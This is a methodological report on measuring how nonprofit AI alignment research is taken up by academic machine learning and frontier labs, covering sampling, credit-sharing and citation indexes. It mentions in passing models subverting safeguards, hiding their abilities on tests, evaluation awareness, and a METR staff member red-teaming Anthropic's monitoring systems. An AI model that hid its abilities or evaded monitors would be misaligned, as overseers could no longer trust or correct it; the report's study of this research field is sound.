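# Measuring the influence of nonprofit AI alignment research on academic machine learning and frontier labs

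## What nonprofit alignment research is and what counts as uptake

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and on keeping those systems under control when they do not. Writers often use the broader term "AI safety" for this and related work. Arb Research, which reviews the field every year, describes technical AI safety as work that prevents future AI systems "from having large unintended negative effects on the world". Some researchers train models to follow instructions or a written set of values. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. Others build tests for dangerous abilities and deception. Control researchers assume that a model may be trying to subvert its safeguards, and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway.

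Much alignment research happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Arb Research's rough guess is that more than 500 full-time staff work on just one approach, repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs after its main training. Universities and government institutes also do some alignment research. Nonprofit alignment research is the part led by organisations outside all three groups. These organisations seldom have their own frontier models, so their findings reduce risk mainly when others act on them. They also have no sales figures from which staff and donors could judge whether anyone has done so.

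### The organisations

The nonprofits divide roughly into research groups, evaluators and fellowship programmes, and several do more than one of these jobs.

Research groups employ staff to work on questions the group chooses. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, studies what could happen if powerful AI systems act against human interests, and develops techniques for managing that risk. Charity Navigator's *Redwood Research Group Inc* page lists it as a 501(c)(3) organisation, the US tax category for charities. FAR.AI, also a nonprofit, describes its work in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* as a pipeline from foundational research to prototypes at near-frontier scale and then to adoption. Its adoption work consists of testing models before release, consulting for their developers and building technical capacity in governments.

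Truthful AI, a Berkeley group that Owain Evans directs, studies dangerous capabilities and dishonesty in language models. Good Ventures, a foundation, records a grant of $1,652,076 for the new group, but lists the recipient as another charity, Effective Ventures Foundation USA. Young groups in this field often begin inside an older charity, so searching grant records for a group's own name can miss its first years.

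Evaluators specialise in measuring models. A third-party evaluation is a test of a lab's model by an outside organisation, often before release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded by donations. It measures what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take gifts from frontier lab employees, but it uses a large amount of free model access from the labs.

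Apollo Research (2026), the other prominent evaluator, announced on 20 January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said that demand for its evaluations was growing and would be hard to serve at scale as a nonprofit. The new company raised money from investors and bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price assessed by an outside firm. Only Apollo's work up to the change therefore counts as nonprofit research. Luthien has since announced the same move, so an assessor should check each organisation's legal form at the date of each paper.

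Fellowship programmes pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. MATS ran a ten-week programme in autumn 2026, mainly in Berkeley and London, and gave each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. Its mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from nonprofits such as Redwood. According to its *Financial Transparency* page, MATS is an independent public charity that another charity sponsored until 2024. Its largest donor in 2025 was the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which gave about $15.5 million. The labs have given it far smaller gifts in kind, most recently OpenAI software access worth an estimated $120,000. The nonprofit Kairos runs SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which is part-time and remote and offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026.

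A nonprofit oversees OpenAI, but the business is now a for-profit public benefit corporation, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) reported. Its research therefore counts as company research here.

Researchers move between nonprofits, companies and universities more freely than the legal categories suggest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which lists unsolved questions in that subfield, has authors from Apollo (then still a nonprofit), FAR.AI, METR, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. How much of the paper is attributed to each institution depends on the rule for dividing credit.

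### Where the work appears

Researchers can share findings most quickly by posting on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where others debate them within days. A more formal version usually goes to arXiv, a public server for preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review. Some papers are later published at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three large machine learning conferences, which accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions and have the role that leading journals have in other sciences. One finding may appear in all of these forms, so references to it can be split across several documents. Evans, for example, pairs each of four recent Truthful AI papers with a blog post.

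*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study on LessWrong, used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. The model marked 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Most of that growth came from researchers with no visible tie to the dedicated safety organisations and funders. In 2026, the study found such a tie in only 150 of 954 safety papers.

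Conference counts leave out a lot of alignment research. In the same data, interpretability had 657 papers over the whole period, control had nine, and research on "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them) had five. Neither of the last two is a negligible topic among alignment researchers. According to the study, a large part of safety work stays in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts.

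Besides research papers, frontier labs publish system cards and safety frameworks, which universities do not produce. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the lab ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied. A safety framework is a lab's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Outside evaluators also publish reports. In 2026, for example, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reviews of two Anthropic risk reports.

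These documents are the main public source on what labs do with outside research, but they are incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' frameworks and found discretionary wording, commitments that changed over time and missing inputs to risk management. A framework is better evidence of what a lab has promised than of what its staff do.

### Noticed, used, made a difference

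People who ask whether research "had impact" may mean that others noticed it, that others used it, or that it changed an outcome. Scholars of research use in other fields have faced the same ambiguity for decades. In healthcare, *A systematic review of the psychometric properties of self-report research utilization measures* counted 42 new measures of research use in the ten years since an earlier review, and found that there was still no precise definition.

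*Uptake* is any observable sign that others noticed or used a piece of research, from a passing citation to a line of borrowed code. *Adoption* is narrower and means that a lab uses the method, test or tool in its own training, testing or release decisions. If a lab only cites a method or repeats the experiment in its own paper, that counts as uptake but not adoption. The *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research.

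Citations, adoption and counterfactual effect can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A nonprofit publishes a theory of why models cheat on tests and, in the same year, a short script that checks whether a model is hiding its abilities. Within two years, 400 academic papers cite the theory, nearly all in an introductory sentence, but no lab uses it. Only six papers cite the script, but one frontier lab runs it before every release. An interview later reveals that the lab's own engineers had been three weeks away from finishing a similar check. The script's counterfactual effect was therefore to start the checks three weeks earlier, which matters a great deal if a dangerous model was due for release in those weeks and very little otherwise.

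Influence is harder to establish in real cases. METR states that it prototyped an approach in which developers scale their safeguards to the measured capabilities of their models, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. On its *Careers* page, METR writes "most major AI developers". Readers can confirm from the labs' published frameworks that such policies exist, but not whether the labs would have written something similar anyway. METR is an interested party on that question.

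AI developers across the field often don't use safety methods that already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from labs, governments, universities and civil society, concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not suffice without stronger incentives for developers to adopt them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the typical company scored 33 percentage points lower on risk treatment than its peers' practices had already shown to be feasible. Low adoption of a nonprofit's method, even a good one, may therefore reflect the lab's incentives more than the quality of the research.

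Measuring adoption also misses one kind of influence. *The intellectual structure and substance of the knowledge utilization field* surveys the work of the sociologist Carol Weiss, who distinguished the instrumental use of research, which informs a particular decision, from conceptual use, which changes how decision makers see a problem. A paper that persuades a lab's staff to worry about deception in models may alter years of their work without anyone copying its method. This counts as uptake, and perhaps a large counterfactual effect, even with little or no adoption.

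### Academic researchers and lab safety teams as audiences

University researchers advance by publishing, and reviewers reward new results. A lab safety team needs something that works on the lab's own models, without requiring too many resources, in time for the next release. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on FAR.AI's site, the leader of one lab team described a turn towards tasks that researchers can test empirically on today's models. The talk's first example was Anthropic's work on a practical problem, a Claude model's awareness that it was being evaluated.

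*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) measured this mismatch in the neighbouring field of agent security by comparing the academic literature with 21 commercial AI agent systems. Fifteen of the systems asked a person to approve actions as the agent ran. None used trust labelling, another mechanism in the comparison, although eight academic papers had studied it. The study attributes the companies' choice to experience with real deployments. The comparison shows that academic attention and industry use can differ in agent security, but not how often they differ in alignment.

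The two settings also differ in what people feel free to discuss. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants at frontier companies said they regularly talked about self-improving AI systems, and that their leaders encouraged it. An academic participant feared being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" for raising the subject. More sceptical interviewees replied that labs answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Lab researchers could be reading a nonprofit paper on such a topic well before academics cite it.

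This picture resembles the "two communities" theory, which holds that research goes unused because of a cultural gap between researchers and the people who could apply their work. de Goede, Putters and colleagues (2010), in *Knowledge in process?*, reviewed that theory for Dutch public health and reported the objection that researchers may already belong to the decision makers' world, leaving no gap to bridge. They preferred a model in which sustained contact between the two sides makes use more likely. The objection fits alignment research well, since lab employees mentor MATS fellows and write papers with nonprofit staff. Through such contact, a lab can also adopt a method its employees heard about in conversation without citing it.

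Confidentiality also hides some uptake. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Some of the work does become public. For example, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Independent research inside the labs is scarce. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical work, lists frontier labs and the translation of findings into practice as subjects that still need research. An assessor therefore can't conclude from a lack of public evidence that a lab has not adopted the research.

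Some nonprofits have already decided which audience matters more to them. A FAR.AI job advertisement, *Research Lead*, tells applicants that what counts is whether labs and governments change how they act, and that publications "aren't the measure". They are still much the easiest thing to count, which is why an assessment usually begins with them:

1. Choose the papers, and decide which organisation led each one, before looking at how well any of them did.
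2. Count the citations and read a sample of them, to learn who noticed the work and what they did with it.
3. Trace methods into frontier labs through the labs' papers, system cards and safety frameworks, and through interviews where staff will talk.
4. Measure the reuse of tests, benchmarks and software, which can spread without citations.
5. Follow the research into laws, standards and other policy documents.
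6. Estimate what would have happened without it. This step comes last because it needs the dates and names that the earlier ones collect: who used the work, when, and what else they had to hand.

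## Choosing the papers and deciding whose they are

An assessor who looks up citations before choosing papers will tend to choose highly cited ones. The assessor can avoid this by writing down the selection rules before measuring anything. These rules cover the period, the test for whether a paper is on topic, the venues, how to treat blog posts, and how to divide credit for joint work between organisations.

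### Rules for the sample

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, released in December 2020, is an early model. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) It was meant partly to help donors compare organisations, and it aimed to cover all the formal research that 17 safety organisations had produced since 2016, about 360 items.

The last year of such a list is the least reliable. Riedel and Deibel found 73 technical safety papers from these organisations in 2019 but only 50 in 2020, and could not explain the fall. Delay may explain part of it, since organisations hear late about their own researchers' papers and a review article can't list work that came after it. An assessor should therefore count only papers published at least a year before the assessment.

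Measuring influence also requires a rule for dating papers. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper, was available by 2017 but reached a journal only in 2020. If it had 30 citations at the end of 2020, its age-adjusted citations (citations divided by age in years) would be about ten counting from 2017 and 30 counting from 2020. The date of first public appearance is the safer choice. It is also the date to use when checking whether an organisation such as Apollo was still a nonprofit.

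The topic test determines which papers count as alignment research. Riedel and Deibel excluded any paper that someone would probably have written even without concerns about transformative AI. This rule leaves out the large general literature on fooling image classifiers, but it requires guessing the authors' motives.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from keywords instead. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. On a hand-labelled test set, the safety terms matched 91 per cent of the safety papers but also 41 per cent of the papers they should have rejected. They therefore had a language model screen the 11,831 papers that matched, and it kept 6,442. Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and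 they agreed with each other on 111. Keywords alone are clearly too crude, but adding a language model and checking a sample of its decisions by hand looks good enough for a first pass.

Restricting the sample to conferences makes papers easier to compare and avoids counting a preprint and its published version twice. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly for that reason. But the restriction is a serious drawback for measuring nonprofit work, some of which may appear only as preprints. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) showed that a model picks up less of a bad habit from flawed training data if the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour. Its preprint record lists no conference. A concurrent paper on the same idea, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, was a poster at ICLR 2026. A conference-only sample would include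 Tan and colleagues' paper, but would include Wichers and colleagues' paper only if a conference accepted it.

Including blog posts can reverse a trend. When Riedel and Deibel added web content, the fall in technical safety work between 2019 and 2020 became a rise, from 125 items to 161. They warned against relying on this result, because a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a paper and their collection of posts was haphazard. They also included a post only if it was already notable in the community, which favours successful work. A rule based on content, such as "every post on the organisation's site that reports a new experiment", avoids that problem. Where the same finding appears as a post, a preprint and a conference paper, the three should count as one item.

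Failed work is the hardest to keep in the sample. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers posts as well as papers and tries to include early and obscure projects, but by its own account it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out the 3,000 or so that were clearly about safety. This method is biased towards the starting papers and against blog posts, as the author acknowledges. But it keeps obscure papers because it selects papers by what they cite, whether or not anyone cites them.

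Neither method finds projects that produced no paper. To find those, the assessor has to start from lists of grants, staff or fellows and ask what each person worked on. Even then, the assessor will undercount some organisations' work. Riedel and Deibel noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had stopped publishing its research by default, and that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative did not require the researchers it supported to acknowledge it.

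### What the 2026 conference study counted

The 2026 LessWrong study used a clear rule to choose its sample, taking all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI safety (meaning frontier models and misalignment), truthfulness and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point rubric.

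| Year | Safety's share | Number on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, but the conferences more than quadrupled in size, so safety's share grew 25-fold. The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024. The last row is missing NeurIPS 2026, but this probably has little effect on the share because safety's share was similar at all three conferences.

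| Subfield | Papers | Subfield | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
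| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

The six largest subfields account for 89 per cent of the papers. Dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming, control and model organisms together account for 103 papers, or 4 per cent, yet groups such as METR, Apollo and Redwood are best known for their work on these subjects. Assessing those groups from conference papers alone would miss most of what they do.

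Deciding which papers the study counts as safety also takes judgement, because the model saw only titles and abstracts and the line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as explainability is unclear. Roytburg and Miller included "explainability" in their safety keywords, while the conference study put it in a class outside safety. The LessWrong researchers published their rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper, so an assessor can check a sample by hand before relying on the totals. They also warn that the count doesn't measure how much any paper reduces serious risks.

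### Why the count cannot show who drew the newcomers in

The researchers separately searched the full texts for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation, programme or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16 per cent) in 2026. The number of linked papers grew 30-fold, while the number without a visible link rose from four to 804.

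These figures are a lower bound. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10 per cent of affiliations, and they could not retrieve the text of another 45 papers from 2026. Even if all 45 had a link, the share would rise only to about 20 per cent.

The data don't show whether nonprofits had little to do with the growth or started a movement that then outgrew them. Affiliations and acknowledgements record employment, money or mentoring, but not why someone chose a subject. The 804 would include a doctoral student who changed subject after reading a Redwood paper, as well as one who changed because chatbots had become a huge business and reviewers had started to welcome safety papers.

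The tracked group also can't serve as a proxy for nonprofits, because it includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the funder that appears most often, in 120 papers, also supports university researchers. To find out what drew newcomers to safety research, an assessor would need evidence about them, such as what their first safety papers cite, what they worked on before, and what they say when asked.

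### Three ways to share the credit

Most alignment papers have authors from several organisations, so an organisation's total depends on how the assessor assigns credit. *Any-affiliation credit* counts a paper in full for every organisation with an author on it. *Lead-organisation credit* counts it only for the organisation judged to have led the work. *Fractional credit* divides the paper and its citations among the organisations according to each one's share of the authors.

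The conference study ranked organisations by the number of papers they led and by the number with any affiliation to them. MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. By any affiliation, Google DeepMind came first with 107, while OpenAI had 74 and Anthropic had 51. Lab employees often mentor or co-write papers that someone else leads, and only the any-affiliation count includes that help.

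MATS leads Google DeepMind by only six papers, partly because of how the researchers applied the rule. They credited a company only when its authors led the paper, but credited a fellowship as the host even when it appeared only in the acknowledgements. They were also deliberately lenient with other non-corporate organisations, crediting Mila with some papers that its members had only mentored or co-written. They say the labs' shares would rise significantly under the same leniency. Treating all organisations the same way might eliminate MATS's lead.

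Fractional credit can be split equally between organisations or in proportion to their authors. In *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, Waltman and van Eck (2015) considered a paper with nine authors from one organisation and one from another. An equal split gives each organisation half the paper, while a split by authors gives them 0.9 and 0.1. They preferred the split by authors (or by listed addresses) because the organisation with nine authors has probably contributed more. Riedel and Deibel split credit equally between organisations because anything finer was too much work, and acknowledged that the real contributions were unlikely to be equal.

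In *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting*, Egghe and Rousseau (2025) trace the disagreement to whether one wants to count that an organisation took part or how much it contributed. They analyse a compromise that raises an organisation's share of the authors to the power 1/*k*. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary fractional credit. As *k* grows, every participant's score approaches 1, which is any-affiliation credit. With *k* = 2, an organisation with four of seven authors scores √(4/7), or 0.76, and one with a single author of the seven scores 0.38.

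### One paper, eleven authors

Wichers and colleagues' paper lists its 11 authors under five affiliations: Anthropic's fellowship, MATS, Constellation (a Berkeley research centre), Redwood Research and Anthropic itself. Different rules for attributing the paper can therefore give very different results.

| Heading | Authors | Any-affiliation | Lead-organisation | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
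| MATS | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5/11 = 0.45 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| Constellation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| Redwood Research | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The lead-organisation column comes from the paper's statement of who did what. Nevan Wichers, an Anthropic fellow, ran the experiments in the four main settings, developed the method for choosing prompts and wrote the first draft. Aram Ebtekar, listed as another Anthropic fellow, did the theory. Three of the MATS authors built a proof of concept and the other two advised, as did everyone from Constellation, Redwood and Anthropic. Anthropic's blog post on the paper also describes the research as part of its fellowship. MATS therefore gets no lead credit, although it has the most authors on the paper.

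It seems better to count the fellowship as part of Anthropic, because Anthropic set up the programme, funds it, and has its own researchers lead the projects. However, Anthropic does not formally employ the fellows, and it hopes that each will finish with a first-authored or co-first-authored paper. Constellation handles the applications and runs the Berkeley workspace, according to Anthropic. Counting the fellowship and Anthropic under one heading gives Anthropic 4/11 of the paper, or 0.36, and reduces the any-affiliation total from five to four.

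The sources also disagree about one author of Wichers and colleagues. MATS lists six of the authors as its fellows, including Ebtekar, but the paper places Ebtekar under Anthropic's programme. Counting Ebtekar under MATS instead raises MATS from 0.45 to 0.55 and lowers Anthropic, including its fellowship, from 0.36 to 0.27. Counting Ebtekar as half for each gives 0.50 and 0.32.

Going by the printed byline, MATS, Constellation and Redwood account for 7/11 of the paper's authors, or 64 per cent. But if nonprofit research has to be led by a nonprofit, the paper doesn't qualify. A funder could truthfully describe it as mostly nonprofit work or as an Anthropic project, depending on which rule it used.

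The rules suit different purposes. Lead-organisation credit is best for judging whether an organisation chooses good questions and carries them through, and it determines which papers belong in a sample of nonprofit research. It gives no credit to the mentors and hosts who made a paper possible. Assigning the lead also takes judgement, so two people should do it separately, without seeing citation counts. Fractional credit is the right basis for adding up a field's output or comparing papers per dollar, because each paper still counts only once. However, it gives a brief adviser as much credit as the person who ran every experiment.

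Any-affiliation credit shows how widely an organisation collaborates and gives an upper limit on its involvement, but it is a poor basis for comparing organisations. Waltman and van Eck point out that it counts joint papers several times, and so favours fields where co-authorship is common and is associated with more citations. It could also inflate the score of a nonprofit that often publishes with well-known labs. Reporting all three numbers takes little extra work, and if a conclusion holds under only one of them, the analyst needs a reason for preferring that one.

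### How a sample of 200 papers shaped its findings

*What holds AI safety together?* is a study of who writes papers with whom. Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in social science chose 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and drew networks linking people or institutions that had written papers together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers, but elite universities were the most central in the network. The labs ranked much lower, which the researchers took as a sign that the labs' research is insular. Fewer than 10 per cent of authors had more than one institutional affiliation across the sample, but they made up over 60 per cent of the top quarter of authors ranked by how often they connect others.

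The researchers wanted their sample to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. They started from landmark papers, added others they found through social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. This is a reasonable way to study a canon, but it cannot show how often a nonprofit's research gets noticed, because every paper in the sample has already been noticed.

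Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, objected that 200 papers was too few and asked whether the sample included work from fellowship programmes. MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Kidd estimated that adding the lists kept by MATS and similar organisations would bring the sample to 400 to 500 papers. He also suggested that universities might look so central because fellowships often use mentors from other institutions. Kidd has an interest in the answer, since a larger sample would make MATS more prominent, but the researchers accepted that the universities' apparent centrality might be an artefact. They added that fellows may also list the university where they are studying as their affiliation, in which case a paper written at a fellowship counts as university work.

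Adding the missing papers would bring in more fellowship research, but work by fellows who list a university affiliation would still count toward the university. To correct this, the researchers would also have to use the fellowships' own records to recode those authors by where they did the work.

Under full counting, every pair of co-authors counts equally, so a paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links and a few huge collaborations can outweigh all the other papers. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (2016) examined a network of universities in which 0.05 per cent of publications produced 62 per cent of the links under full counting and 4 per cent under fractional counting. The safety study divided each link in its network of individual authors by √(*n* − 1), which only partly corrects for this. A paper with 101 authors still adds 505 times as much weight as a paper with two,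 whereas full fractional counting would make it about 50 times. Large lab reports with long author lists therefore still strongly affect who appears connected to whom.

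## Counting citations in machine learning research

A citation count means little without the name of its index and the date of the search, so the assessor should record both. The assessor should then find each already chosen paper in an index, merge its duplicate records, remove self-citations, adjust for age and field, and report the results so that one famous paper can't dominate them.

### Choosing an index

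Three free indexes cover machine learning well enough to be useful. Google Scholar is Google's search engine for academic documents. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI runs Semantic Scholar, and OpenAlex is an open database that anyone can download.

Google Scholar usually finds the most citations. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) describes an earlier comparison of about 3.1 million citations to 2,500 documents from 2006. Google Scholar covered more of these citations than Web of Science and Scopus (the main subscription indexes) or Microsoft Academic Graph, which supplied some of OpenAlex's data. The 2,500 documents predate nearly all alignment research, so the size of Google Scholar's lead may have changed. Its main drawback is that it offers no official way to download the list of papers behind a count, which makes it hard to search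 automatically or to check.

OpenAlex provides that list, and its coverage of established institutions is good. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) counted papers in leading journals. In computer science, OpenAlex's total was 2.4 per cent below Scopus's, and the two indexes' counts were within 10 per cent of each other for 74 per cent of the 90 institutions.

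Alignment research depends much more on preprints, which OpenAlex covers less well. Miura (2025) calculated that OpenAlex was missing about 24 per cent of arXiv's computer science papers, mostly ones from 2007 to 2021. OpenAlex also lists some papers without their references, so every work those papers cite loses a citation. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026) found that such gaps were common in OpenAlex, and worse for articles from less prestigious institutions and journals.

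Semantic Scholar also lists citing papers. The simplest way to judge its coverage for a particular assessment is to look up the same 30 papers in all three indexes and compare the counts. A reasonable plan is to take the headline count from Google Scholar and use one of the other two to examine who cites the papers.

The date of a citation search matters because the indexes keep changing. In *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, a user who audited one institution's records found that OpenAlex's count of the institution's 2024 publications grew by about 19 per cent between two copies of the database made six months apart. About 5 per cent of the earlier records had also disappeared from the institution's list. Assessors comparing organisations should therefore look them all up in the same week.

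### Why searching by organisation can fail

Searching a citation index by an organisation's name can miss all of its papers. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex this way for five AI companies and six American universities. They found no papers from Anthropic and had to collect its research from its website.

That finding describes OpenAlex in early 2025, and the database has since changed a lot, sometimes for the worse. Najko Jahn reported in *Decrease in affiliation metadata* that only about 6 per cent of the articles Elsevier published in 2025 had any affiliation data after OpenAlex rebuilt its system. OpenAlex announced in its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) that it had since restored 23.9 million missing affiliation entries, which reconnected about 20 million works to institutions. Those works may not include Anthropic's papers,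 so anyone relying on OpenAlex should repeat the search and compare the result with the company's publications page.

Other databases have had similar trouble. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists nine AI articles for 2014 to 2024 on its *Anthropic* company profile. Strauss and colleagues credited the company with 62 papers up to March 2025, even after subtracting the shares of outside co-authors. Their count included research blog posts, which explains part of the difference, but nine is still far too low.

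The same problem is likely to affect small nonprofits. OpenAlex's *Institutions and Raw Affiliation String Parsing* explains that an algorithm matches each author's stated affiliation to an entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of research organisations. According to OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*, matching is especially unreliable for companies and for small institutes that have short names or no ROR record. Errors can go in both directions, and staff found 6,191 wrongly merged names among 192 organisations on security watch lists.

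Searches by institution can also miss papers from very large collaborations, because they cover only each paper's first 100 authors (Fattori, 2026, *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*). A nonprofit researcher listed 140th on a lab's report would not bring that report into the nonprofit's results.

COMET (2026) partly remedies this with an open dataset of the affiliations printed in every arXiv paper up to December 2025. An assessor could use it to find papers that an organisation has left off its own list, but should still start from the hand-made list and use the index only to look up each title.

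### Matching titles and merging versions

Strauss and colleagues took their citation counts from Google Scholar through a commercial search service. They searched for each title and took the first relevant result, then tried exact matching, then "fuzzy" matching, which tolerates small differences in wording. This left only 43 papers without a count.

They still missed OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which described the training method behind ChatGPT's predecessor and had about 13,000 citations. Their dataset contained only an earlier version under another title, with no citations. All the authors were at OpenAI, so the company should have been credited with all 13,000 in addition to the 17,709 citations it received. Its average would have risen from 278 citations per paper to about 480. An assessor should therefore look up an organisation's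 best-known papers by hand, even if the automatic matching seems good.

Stricter matching has the opposite problem of leaving papers out. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) looked for AI papers in OpenAlex by their arXiv identifiers where possible and otherwise accepted only perfect title matches. The researchers discarded every paper with an inconclusive match, at this and later steps, and lost a large part of their data. For a nonprofit with 40 papers, it is better to resolve the doubtful cases by hand. A paper that can't be found should be recorded as missing, not as having zero citations.

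Miura noted that OpenAlex often holds a preprint and its published version as separate records with separate citations. Adding the two counts can count some citing papers twice. If 40 papers cite the preprint and 30 cite the conference version, with 10 papers on both lists, the merged total is 60, not 70. The citing papers may also have duplicate records that need merging.

The assessor next removes self-citations, where the citing and cited papers share at least one author. If 12 of those 60 papers are self-citations, 48 remain. If the headline count comes from Google Scholar, the assessor can reduce it by the same proportion, so a count of 90 would become roughly 72. The assessor should also separately report citations between colleagues who have never written a paper together. This matters most for fellowships. MATS has trained more than 630 researchers, and an ordinary self-citation check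 would count citations between those who have never written together as coming from outside the program.

### Adjusting for age and field

Age-adjusted citations correct for the head start that older papers have:

age-adjusted citations = *c* / *t*

where *c* is the number of citations and *t* is the paper's age in years. This treats citations as arriving at a steady rate, which they don't. It works badly for very new papers, since one that gets five citations in its first month would score 60 a year.

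Fields also differ in how much their authors cite. Field-normalised citations compare a paper with others of the same kind:

field-normalised citations = *c* / *e*

where *e* is the average number of citations to papers from the same field and year. A score of 1 means that the paper is cited as much as the average for its group. Because *e* comes from papers of the same age, this also corrects for age, and the two adjustments should not be applied together.

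An invented example shows why the choice matters:

| Paper | Citations | Age in years | Age-adjusted | Group average | Field-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, 2023 | 90 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 1.5 |
| AI control, 2025 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |

The papers tie on age-adjusted citations, but the control paper has done much better for its subject and year.

For a whole organisation, the assessor can average these scores, weighting each paper by the organisation's fractional credit if several organisations share it. The average is sensitive to the choice of comparison group. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, reports an average of 28 citations for safety articles and 16 for AI articles. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported 33 and 16 for 2017 to 2022. By the newer figures, a safety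 paper with 28 citations would score 1.0 against other safety papers but 1.75 against AI as a whole. A nonprofit whose papers were typical of safety research would therefore look well above average if it used the second comparison.

ETO deliberately defines "safety" very broadly, so its figures cover more than the subject most alignment nonprofits work on. The notable research clusters it highlighted included work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning. The figures also combine authors from every kind of organisation, so they can't be used to compare nonprofit papers with the rest of AI.

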